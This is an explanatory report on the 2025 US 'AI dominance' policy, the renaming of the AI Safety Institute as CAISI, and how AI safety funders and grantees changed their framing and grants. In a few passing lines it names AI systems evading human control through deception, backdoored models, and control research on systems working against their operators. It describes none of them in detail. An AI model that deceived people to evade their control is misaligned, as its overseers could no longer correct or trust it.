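# How AI safety funders and grantees responded to the 2025 US policy of AI dominance

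## What US policy changed in 2025 and who had to respond

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it deals with catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm from events such as an engineered pandemic, a major cyberattack or people losing control of AI systems. In the United States, a small number of private donors fund much of this work. The organisations they fund, called grantees, include research laboratories, university groups, think tanks and advocacy groups.

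From October 2023 to January 2025, AI safety funders and grantees dealt with a White House that used much of their vocabulary. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI whose first principle was that the technology must be safe and secure. Donald Trump cancelled that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and six months later his administration published its own AI policy, titled *Winning the Race*. That policy reflects the dominance framing, the view that the main aim of AI policy is for the United States to lead the world and beat China. People whose work was based on the dangers of AI had to decide how to talk to a government with that aim.

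### What the Biden order asked of AI companies

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and the next president can cancel it. In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden mostly told agencies to study things and write guidance. But in section 4.2, he also directed the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The Secretary was to do this under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government make demands on industry for national defence.

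To meet the definition of that term, a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers set during training). It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. These examples roughly summarize what people in the catastrophic-risk field worry about.

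Companies with such models had to report:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the parameters, which are enough to run a copy of it) and how they guarded them;
- what they had found by red-teaming, that is, by structured attempts to bring out dangerous behaviour, and what they had done about it.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definitions, the reporting thresholds were 10²⁶ computing operations in training for most models, 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

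All of this was a duty to tell. Nothing in section 4.2 let an official delay or forbid a release.

It is somewhat unclear how far the reporting duty ever took effect. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports that would look six months ahead, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The administration never made that rule final, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer by the Washington AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which therefore calls the requirements "theoretical". Yet the Biden White House claimed, a year after the order, that agencies had already used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests,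 and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) treats the duty as in force until the day Trump took office. The accounts are consistent if the department demanded reports directly under the Act while the permanent rule was still a draft. Either way, the exchanges were confidential, and outsiders have little basis for judging how much the reports improved safety.

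### What went on 20 January and what stayed

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which lists it as item (ggg) among 78 Biden-era actions. The statement of purpose discusses diversity programmes, the border and climate policy but doesn't mention AI. Trump had given his reasons earlier in a campaign platform, where he said the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Some of his backers objected more specifically to the order's reporting requirement. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had said in 2024 that the country was about to hamstring itself while China pressed ahead.

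Revoking Biden's AI order had a limited practical effect. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that agencies had already written their reports, so the work under the order was complete whether or not Trump rescinded it. Biden's limits on chip exports stayed for the time being, as did the US AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tested new models and wrote guidance on testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation explained at the time that the institute could survive the revocation because the Commerce Department had created it under powers that predated the order.

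The reports required under the Defense Production Act lost their legal basis, and a general freeze on new regulation stopped both the quarterly reporting rule and a companion rule that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 again addressed early access to advanced models, but on different terms. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that developers may voluntarily give the government 30 days to examine a new model before it goes to other trusted partners, and warns of gaps in coverage if a major developer declines.

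### The January order and the Paris speech

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). The order made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Three White House advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify whatever obstructed the new policy, which the agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how the government buys and uses AI.

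The word "dominance" was new, but Biden had also written that the speed of AI progress compelled the United States to lead, for the sake of its security, economy and society. He also counted safeguards as part of leadership and promised to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors", while Trump's order does neither.

Vice President JD Vance presented the policy abroad on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023. Vance drew attention to the change of name. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reported that he told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", a line that safety groups heard repeated for months. He said it would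 be won by building, from power plants to chip factories. He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, which *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) interpreted as criticism of Europe.

The United States then declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration on responsible AI. Britain also declined, and within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped the institute's work on bias and disinformation. Staff from the US AI Safety Institute were not invited to the summit, according to Axios.

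### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

About a week after the speech, reporters learned that the administration planned to fire as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at NIST. The cuts would fall on probationary staff, usually those in their first year on the job. Most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were probationary because the institute was little more than a year old. Its director had announced her departure two weeks before the reports. It is unclear whether anyone was targeting the institute, and Axios noted that its staff may simply have been the easiest to fire.

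The protests are an early sample of how advocates chose to speak to the new government. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) includes three of them. Givens argued that closing the institute would do nothing to make American companies more competitive. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for rules on catastrophic risk, said the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological dangers, at an immense cost to national security. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". All three argued that the cuts would damage American leadership, and none attacked that goal.

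Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts and that an early draft of the press release left its responsibilities largely unchanged. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the final name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety." Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

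Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, interpreted the renaming as a shift in focus from long-term risk to speed. They compared it with the institute's founding premise that beneficial AI depends on safety, and with a proposal by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to turn the institute into a single "front door" between industry and government. They also analysed the 10,068 public comments to the White House on its upcoming action plan. By their count, close to 94% of civil society submissions put public interest, responsible AI and safety first, while 41% of those from large technology companies favoured going faster. The commenters were not a representative sample of the public, so the figures are better evidence of organised opinion than of voters' views. The article is an opinion piece from early July, so it could not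 take into account the considerable work that the administration gave the renamed body three weeks later.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, a day after the 180-day deadline. It has three parts, called pillars.

The first part, on innovation, mostly aims to remove obstacles. Agencies are to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and the Federal Trade Commission is to review investigations opened under Biden in case they burden AI companies. The budget office is to work with agencies so that federal AI money does not go to states with burdensome AI laws. This is a soft form of preemption, overriding state law with federal policy, although the White House added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. This part also encourages open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, and promotes the use of AI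 in the civil service and the armed forces.

The second part deals with infrastructure. It calls for faster permits for data centres and chip factories, federal land for them, a larger electricity grid, and training for the electricians and technicians who would build it all. It also covers the security of critical infrastructure and a federal capacity to respond when AI systems fail.

The third part covers foreign policy. The United States would sell its full range of AI technology, from chips to applications, to countries that join an American alliance, and use export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to keep advanced computing from its adversaries. The White House proposed closer enforcement of these controls, including through chip features that verify a chip's location, and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. It also set out to counter Chinese influence in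 the international bodies that discuss AI rules.

Inside this programme sat several things that safety groups had wanted. How far they can claim the credit is a separate question.

| Subject | What the White House recommended | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and control | A programme to explain how models reach their outputs, keep them under control and harden them against attack; priority for the same subjects in the next national research plan | The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation |
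| Evaluations | Guidelines for agencies that test AI systems, meetings of researchers at least twice a year, and secure sites for trials | NIST and CAISI, with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation |
| Security assessments of frontier models | Tests of the most advanced American models for cyber and weapons risks, in partnership with their developers; tests of adversaries' models for backdoors | CAISI |
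| Biosecurity | A requirement that federally funded research institutions use only suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar material that screen orders and verify customers, with enforcement behind it | No lead agency for the requirement; the White House science office for data sharing among suppliers |

The reasons had changed more than the activities. The new argument for interpretability research was that the military cannot rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict, and the argument for testing American frontier models was that they preview what adversaries will soon have. A researcher could do much the same work under the old or new reasons, at least until the two called for different research.

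The White House plan gave CAISI, which had dropped "safety" from its name the month before, more to do than the old institute's critics might have expected. Besides the tasks in the table, CAISI was to help study Chinese models for censorship, set security standards for data centres and plan the response to AI incidents. The plan gave it no money. The entries are "recommended policy actions" with almost no dates and no sums, and the administration was then proposing cuts to NIST's budget.

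The White House dropped the Biden order's reporting duty for AI developers. Its plan lists the end of that order as an achievement and does not require developers to disclose anything, and the security tests depend on their cooperation. NIST is to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk, a voluntary guide that many organisations use. Nothing replaces Biden's commitments on civil rights and on collective bargaining over AI at work. The last two changes hurt groups that work on discrimination and labour more than those concerned with catastrophe, so the two camps had different reasons to be angry in July 2025.

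Two omissions directly affected the catastrophic-risk field. The plan names cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and security vulnerabilities as risks for frontier testing, but leaves out evasion of human control, the third danger in Biden's definition. The promise to work with competitors on safety had also given way to a contest with China in the bodies where an international agreement might take shape.

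### Who pays for AI safety work, and whom they pay

Some grantees do technical research. They study the inner workings of models, build tests for dangerous abilities, or design ways to control a system even if it is working against its operators. Others write policy proposals, brief congressional staff, place technologists in government jobs, train newcomers to the field or campaign in public. One organisation may do two or three of these.

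Most AI safety groups depend on a handful of donors. A think tank that studies loss of control over AI has little to sell. Government grants for this work have been small, and the big general-purpose foundations came to the subject late, if at all. AI companies have plenty of money and some interest in the research, but a group that wants to criticise them has good reason not to depend on their funding. That leaves a few wealthy people, several of them from the technology industry, who became convinced that advanced AI could be catastrophic well before most politicians had heard the argument.

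The main donors are these:

- Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work.
- Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, is the main source of the money that Coefficient Giving directs.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mostly the money of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype.
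- The Future of Life Institute campaigns on its own account and also makes grants, thanks largely to a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.
- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors who want to give in this area and runs funds on their behalf.
- The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from many people and makes mostly small grants, often to individual researchers.

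Because AI safety has so few funders, a decision by one of them affects many organisations. If the largest funder concludes that a certain way of talking to Washington is hopeless, dozens of organisations may find it harder to hire for it. US tax law also bars private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying and limits lobbying by the charities they support, so the boldest political work tends to need a separate legal entity and a different kind of donor.

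### Three ways to answer

The responses fall into three broad groups, though an organisation can belong to more than one, and some donors fund several.

One was the security and leadership framing, which presents AI safety work as protecting national security and supporting American leadership. Green-Lowe and Carson were using it in February 2025. The items in the table above give advocates an opening for this argument. Officials who will not listen to safety arguments may still fund tests of bioweapons risk, and tighter export controls appeal both to people who want to compete with China and to people who want to keep powerful systems in few hands. The worry is that advocates who argue this way lend support to the race and may lose the standing to object when leadership and safety conflict.

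Others took the anti-race position that competing to build ever more capable AI first is itself the danger, and that governments should agree to stop or limit it. They consider the same list of measures irrelevant, because better tests do little good if the United States has committed to continuing whatever the tests find. They call for a slowdown, a deliberate reduction in the pace of the most advanced development, through company restraint, law or treaty. In 2025, the official policy of the White House was to refuse such a slowdown.

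The remaining response was to look for new political allies, among Republicans as well as Democrats, and to treat the White House as one power among several. Congress had already shown some independence that summer. Weeks before the plan came out, the Senate removed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, with members of both parties voting against the moratorium.

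## What the large funders said and what they paid for

In its 2025 public statements, Coefficient Giving accepted one part of the dominance framing, the need to stay ahead of authoritarian states, and did not address the rest. It also renamed its AI programme. Meanwhile, its main donor, Good Ventures, declined to fund some conservative advocacy, and this limit mattered more once Republicans controlled the White House and Congress.

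### An advantage for democracies

Coefficient explained its thinking in three essays, the last of which appeared in October 2025. The second, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by chief executive Alexander Berger and president Emily Oehlsen, lists what had changed since Coefficient began funding the field in 2015. AI had advanced quickly, more experts agreed about the worst risks, and researchers had begun to find evidence of those risks in real systems. Governments had also started to compete, and Berger and Oehlsen thought it very important that democracies keep their "competitive advantage" over authoritarian states.

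Trump's order of January 2025 made dominance by one country the goal. Berger and Oehlsen made a weaker claim, that a group of countries should keep an advantage, and they mention it as background to work with other goals. Their grants are meant to help outsiders see what new AI systems can do, to develop safeguards, and to train the people needed for both.

Their list of risks supports both sides of the argument about the race. They fear that authoritarian governments could use AI surveillance and personalised propaganda to entrench themselves, which is a reason to want democracies in front. They also fear that military and information systems could change too fast for governments to react, so that a crisis escalates by accident, and a race makes that more likely. They don't say which concern should take priority if keeping the lead required less caution.

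The worry about other countries predated 2025, so it would be wrong to read the 2025 sentence as vocabulary borrowed from Trump. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Coefficient's grants on AI governance and policy, asked whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by favouring development in states with lower safety standards. He had no answer at the time.

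Two of Berger and Oehlsen's other principles made it easier to talk to a Republican government. They called it a mistake to pull safety into partisan frames, since American lawmaking usually needs votes from both parties. They also said that they often find proposed rules on smaller harms too restrictive and are typically sceptical of regulation that would do little about worst-case risks. This view set Coefficient somewhat apart from the groups that the White House had angered over discrimination and labour.

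Berger and Oehlsen's essay approvingly cites the bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act as an example of proposals that would require large AI developers to adopt certain safety and security practices. The AI Action Plan contains no such requirement. The essay also cites SB 53, a California bill, at a time when the White House wanted to discourage states from regulating AI. Berger and Oehlsen approved of the federal bill for the duty it would place on developers, not for its reference to dominance. They also say that Coefficient has funded only some of the policy work they list, so the citation is not evidence that it paid for the bill.

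Muehlhauser, in what he called a personal view, has described the danger in stronger terms than his employer has. He wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose power over their lives. He wanted people who are surer of this than he is to argue it loudly, because he saw a lack of political will as the main obstacle to action. Yet he credited most of the concrete progress, including chip export controls and the companies' own safety policies, to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. A grantmaker with these views has reason to fund campaigners as well as think tanks, though his account of past progress is a stronger argument for funding think tanks.

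### A new name for the AI programme

On 15 October 2025 Coefficient changed the programme's name from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI. Coefficient calls AI "transformative" if it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) gives the reasons for the new name. Because most of the funder's AI grants aim to reduce risk, some people had concluded that it opposed AI development, or technological progress in general. To correct them, it described itself as strongly pro-technology and pointed to its funding of scientific research. It also thought that some of the best opportunities for donors might lie in helping society reach the largest benefits of AI, although it called this a young area of research and said its own thinking was unfinished. Two lesser reasons were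 that the new name is shorter and that it says what the funder supports rather than what it opposes.

Coefficient said it was not leaving any area of grantmaking and would judge proposals as before. It said the vast majority of its AI funding still went to reducing catastrophic risk, and that if anything it expected to broaden its work.

The announcement does not mention Trump or federal policy. Still, the programme dropped the word "risks" four months after the Commerce Department took "safety" out of the name of its AI institute, and in both cases the stated purpose included correcting an impression of hostility to the technology. The spending gives some support to the claim of continuity. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reported that technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. But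 the figure covers laboratory research and does not show whether Coefficient wanted its Washington grantees to speak differently.

When the whole organisation dropped the name Open Philanthropy a month later, Berger attributed the change to its growing work with donors other than Good Ventures.

### What Good Ventures would not fund

Coefficient mostly recommends grants that other funders pay for. For years that funder was almost always Good Ventures, and people in the field talked about the two as if they were one organization. By 2024 they had separated enough that Good Ventures could turn down a proposal Coefficient liked.

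Around the change of government, Muehlhauser said that Good Ventures had indicated some time earlier that it did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He called the boundary fuzzy and said it might move. He rejected the stronger claim, then circulating, that Good Ventures avoided anything even slightly right of center. He said it funded plenty of work that engages Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowships, which place technologists in government offices, and would probably fund more under a Republican Congress. His own team also passed conservative proposals to other donors.

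He then argued that the limit should hardly affect anyone's plans. His team had looked for right-of-center policy work on catastrophic AI risk for years and had found only a few proposals good enough to recommend. He said that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for such work, but that there were too few projects to spend it on.

One of his critics asked him what the "some kinds" were. The critic thought Good Ventures could fairly decline work that conflicts with its values, but needed to be open about this because it's so large that others plan around it. For example, someone who knew that a niche had no funder might take a well-paid job to fund it.

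A second critic challenged the claim that money was plentiful. The critic estimated that Good Ventures accounted for about 95% of the giving that Coefficient influenced, and that outside donors turned down most of what Coefficient referred to them. The critic argued that founders who saw this would expect trouble if they worked with the political right, and many would never start. The critic added that Coefficient's staff mostly lacked contact with people who could do this work well, partly because of earlier choices by Coefficient and Good Ventures. Muehlhauser disputed the 95% figure, especially for his own team, which he said had consistently helped such projects find money. He asked the critic to send any promising people to Coefficient's open call for proposals.

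Both sides agreed that Coefficient saw few good conservative proposals, but they disagreed about why. If hardly anyone on the right wanted to work on catastrophic AI risk, Good Ventures' limit did the field little harm. If people stayed away because the largest donor was closed to them, the limit itself caused the shortage. Either explanation is consistent with few proposals arriving, even after a long search. A better test would be how many credible groups appear once donors with conservative sympathies offer money openly.

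Coefficient's later publications somewhat support the critics. But the critic's estimate of the share of money from Good Ventures was probably too high. Coefficient reports that other donors supplied over $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed in 2025, more than twice what they supplied the year before. These totals cover all causes, though, including global health, and the critic was discounting grants that the other donors would have made anyway.

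Muehlhauser's position on the availability of projects is harder to reconcile with the third essay, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* told potential donors that Coefficient sometimes found outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chose not to pursue. Its one example was that "some conservative groups" whose AI policy work might be influential and helpful may not suit Good Ventures. It also said that Coefficient could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant, meaning the last one Good Ventures would still think worth making. That multiple covers all of AI safety, and some of it comes from matching arrangements. Even so, conservative groups would be an odd example to choose if other donors were already offering more money than the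 good conservative projects could use.

Coefficient also argued that a donor's identity matters in politics because it affects who will listen to a policy group, whereas a malaria charity can buy the same bed nets with anyone's money. It said right-of-center groups gain from having identifiably right-of-center funders, just as a group working on European policy gains from European ones. Many of its main grantees also wanted less than half of their budget to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can let such a group accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. If this is right, a change of mind at Good Ventures would only partly solve the problem, because a conservative think tank funded by a Facebook co-founder known for giving to Democrats would still have to justify that funding to Republican staff.

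### Testing the words against the grants

One could test whether Coefficient moved toward security-minded groups after January 2025 by sorting its American policy grants by type of recipient and comparing the years before and after. It would be reasonable to count each grant in the year Coefficient made it, except for multi-year grants, which would be spread evenly over their terms. A recipient would count as a US policy group if it mostly writes for American officials or lobbies them. The public data allow only a rough version of this comparison.

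Coefficient publishes a database of its grants. In August 2026 Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public view, combined it with other funders' records in a database called Trace. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding and over 4,500 grants at launch. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the labels for cause area and may have got some wrong, and that it guessed the totals of funders who don't report their giving. A search of Trace for "policy" would therefore be affected by errors that nobody has measured.

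Coefficient's own records have gaps too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that the database omitted Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million in 2026 to the alignment research organisation Resolution, and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their operators. Coefficient also adds grants late and seems to change their dates or categories. In the two weeks before 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for one of its funds fell from $97 million to $85 million.

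The individual grant records are more reliable, and two of them concern Washington think tanks. Before Trump's return, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,149,398 over three years, or about $1.7 million a year, to the Center for a New American Security, which specialises in defence and foreign policy, for work on AI policy and governance. In 2025 it recommended $11,510,081 over two years, or nearly $5.8 million a year, to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* reproduces the 2025 record and lists the grant's subjects as AI policy and standards, the governance of computing power, and international governance.

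The second grant is more than three times as large per year, but it is general support for a whole organisation and the earlier one paid for a single line of work, so the difference doesn't show a trend. Coefficient gave the same aim for both, reducing potential risks from advanced AI, and mentioned American leadership in neither. It had also been funding the security establishment well before 2025, and lists among its past successes its support for the Center for a New American Security and for RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military, to study enforcement mechanisms built into chips and the protection of model weights. In July 2025 the White House proposed chips that can verify their location, and Coefficient's grantees had been working on related ideas under Biden.

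There is also some sign that Coefficient's policy giving grew. Its call for AI governance proposals, which closed on 25 January 2026, asked for research that works out the details and drawbacks of policy options, and for reviews that make existing research easier to use. In the closing notice, reproduced by the grant-listing site Granted AI, Coefficient said it expected its AI governance giving to keep growing in 2026 but wanted its staff to spend more time finding important gaps themselves.

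In September 2026 Coefficient announced that it had hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the United States to do more science and build things faster. His background fits the pro-technology image that Coefficient had been trying to present for a year, but one appointment is little evidence of what he will fund.

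Coefficient Giving's announcement, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), gives the largest funding figures in this report. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

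These totals do not measure policy grants, and the amount spent on policy cannot be found by subtraction. Manifund found 189 grants worth $324.3 million listed for 2025 in the whole Navigating Transformative AI fund, which includes policy. That is already less than the $351 million. Adding the $85 million listed in a second fund, for opportunities across global catastrophic risks, and then subtracting the $351 million leaves about $58 million, but the second fund also pays for things other than AI policy. The two sets of figures follow different rules, so the difference between them is meaningless.

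Coefficient gave two reasons for spending faster. Its staff had come to think that transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and they expected a wave of new donors and wanted organisations ready to use the money. Neither reason concerns Trump's policy. Berger connected the technical work to government in comments to the news site Semafor, reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He said donors could build expertise before governments were ready to regulate, and regulators could later hire the experts. He also said companies should not necessarily be regulating themselves. Coefficient can follow this plan under an administration opposed to AI regulation, because the hiring can wait for the next administration.

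### What other funders did

Other funders had their own priorities, though Coefficient's size can obscure them. Manifund's estimates of AI safety giving provide a sense of scale. Manifund calls them best guesses, and they overlap where one funder pays another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
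| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | More than a dozen donors in several countries |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |

Tallinn's stated priorities were the furthest from federal policy. Manifund's summary of them includes certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, committees with a veto over AI projects, and off-switches. His support for speed limits shows that he has not adopted the aim of winning an AI race, though he also wants to fund good uses of AI, such as healthcare tools.

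All applicants to his Survival and Flourishing Fund are eligible for its main track, and they may also flag their work for a "freedom" track or a "fairness" track, each with its own evaluators. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that some values that would benefit everyone happen to have mostly left-wing or mostly right-wing champions at a given time, and that evaluators looking for consensus may neglect them, so each value gets evaluators who care about it. The fund insists that neither track is for left-wing or right-wing politics as such, though their names suggest an appeal to both sides. It created both tracks in 2024, so they were not a response to Trump's 2025 policy.

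Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025) told applicants that it had set aside $2 million to $4 million for each special track. But the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts the freedom evaluators' recommendations at $13.99 million and the fairness evaluators' at $1.8 million, out of $34.33 million in all. The list of recipients does not support the shift to the right that these totals seem to suggest.

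The table below covers eight recipients in that round that mainly work on American AI policy or campaign about it. It leaves out groups whose main product is research or forecasting. Judging borderline cases differently would change the total.

| Recipient | What it does | Total recommended | From freedom evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Polls the public about AI and promotes the results | $1,635,000 | $584,000 |
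| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Argues for halting the race to superintelligence | $1,607,000 | $1,561,000 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Security research for government | $1,022,000 | $749,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Right-of-center technology think tank | $777,000 | $355,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying | $772,000 | $228,000 |
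| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Policy research | $572,000 | $538,000 |
| Encode | Youth-led advocacy | $516,000 | $504,000 |
| Secure AI Project | Advocacy for AI safety laws | $383,000 | $331,000 |

Grants to the eight groups total $7.28 million, about a fifth of the round, and two thirds of that came from the freedom evaluators. Those evaluators gave more to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the AI race, than to RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation combined. But nearly all of the institute's money was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors contribute. The fairness evaluators gave the eight groups almost nothing and spent most of their small sum on universities and research centres.

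Tallinn's money in 2025 therefore backed both people who want to stop the AI race and people who advise the government pursuing it. The think tank's $777,000 is a substantial sum for a conservative group to receive from a donor who wants off-switches for AI, but it is the only such group in the table. The fund gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, so its total after the change of government was within the range of the previous two years.

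Its 2026 round was much larger, at $63.13 million, and for the first time had a second funder, Moskovitz, who gave $29.03 million. Evaluators on the freedom track again went far beyond their budget, with $31.22 million against an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. The round gave Moskovitz a new way to fund groups through evaluators whom Coefficient did not employ, and it could in time reach groups that do not suit Good Ventures. The fund's organisers admitted to confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and some applications that the evaluators had recommended went unfunded. Manifund also reports that the organisers set up a panel of outside groups, including the Foundation for American Innovation, to comment on disputed grants, and that the organisers do not want to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public argument about AI. How they apply that condition will matter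 a good deal to campaigners against the AI race.

Longview Philanthropy is harder to assess because its donors and most of its grants are private. It directed more than $75 million to all its causes in 2025, and its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. According to Manifund, that count is the only figure Longview publishes for any single fund. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what share of its money went to American policy, or to which side.

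Some grants are also harder to trace because the money passes through an intermediary. When Tallinn's fund supports the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, the list gives the receiving charity as Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs donate part of their earnings. Sorting grants by receiving charity would therefore misclassify this one.

The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI developers' industry body. It began in October 2023 with more than $10 million and has kept to technical questions. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists later projects, including tests of AI agents' skill at cyberattacks and a study of how much AI helps people attack industrial control systems. These subjects suit a government interested in weapons and cyber risks, but the companies had chosen that direction under Biden. The fund named its last grantees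 in December 2025 and seems to be closing down.

Funding from small donors also fell. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to give $5 million to $6 million a year, gave $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed friction within their parent organisation over certain grants, including some that touched on policy. The Future of Life Institute, which openly criticised the AI race, listed eight grants for 2025, totalling $7.08 million.

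Jason Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 after funders declined to support it. It lobbied Congress for binding rules, the kind of work US tax law makes hardest for foundations to fund. It is not on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list of 2025 recipients.

Fear of the new administration is a poor explanation for that absence, because the same list includes the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project, which also press for laws. Tallinn's evaluators were willing to pay for advocacy, so either the Center did not apply or they preferred other groups. Still, a group that asks Congress for strict rules has very few possible donors, and a handful of refusals can close it.

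### Money from AI company shareholders

The funders' dependence on Good Ventures may end soon, because many people are about to become rich from AI. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger said that giving away a tenth of that each year would come to around $40 billion, which is four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends but less than a tenth of American philanthropy. Both figures depend on listings that had not happened when he spoke, and he said he had basically no idea how much would reach Coefficient.

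Even a small part of that money would noticeably increase funding for AI safety. Coefficient put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, and guessed that this was about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies AI safety received between $450 million and $750 million, so an extra $1 billion would more than double the 2024 total.

New donors would ease some of the difficulties described above. A conservative engineer with Anthropic shares could fund the groups that Good Ventures won't, and grantees could more easily keep any one donor below half of their budget. An organisation that lost Coefficient's support would have other donors to approach.

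One concern is that the source of this money could influence what it funds. A foundation that holds shares in an AI company gets richer as the company does, and fast AI development with few legal limits is good for the shares, at least until something goes badly wrong. Donors with such holdings might sincerely want safety and still favor a version of it that keeps their company ahead. The security and leadership framing is the obvious candidate, since its supporters call for chip controls and government testing but don't ask anyone to stop. Donors wouldn't need to give orders, because a think tank hoping for a grant can guess which papers would be unwelcome.

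However, some of these shareholders work at the labs because they take the danger seriously, and they may be willing to fund people who criticise their employers. Good Ventures' history is mildly reassuring, because Coefficient's staff and grantees have often criticised leading AI companies in public. Muehlhauser has offered doubters a list of examples.

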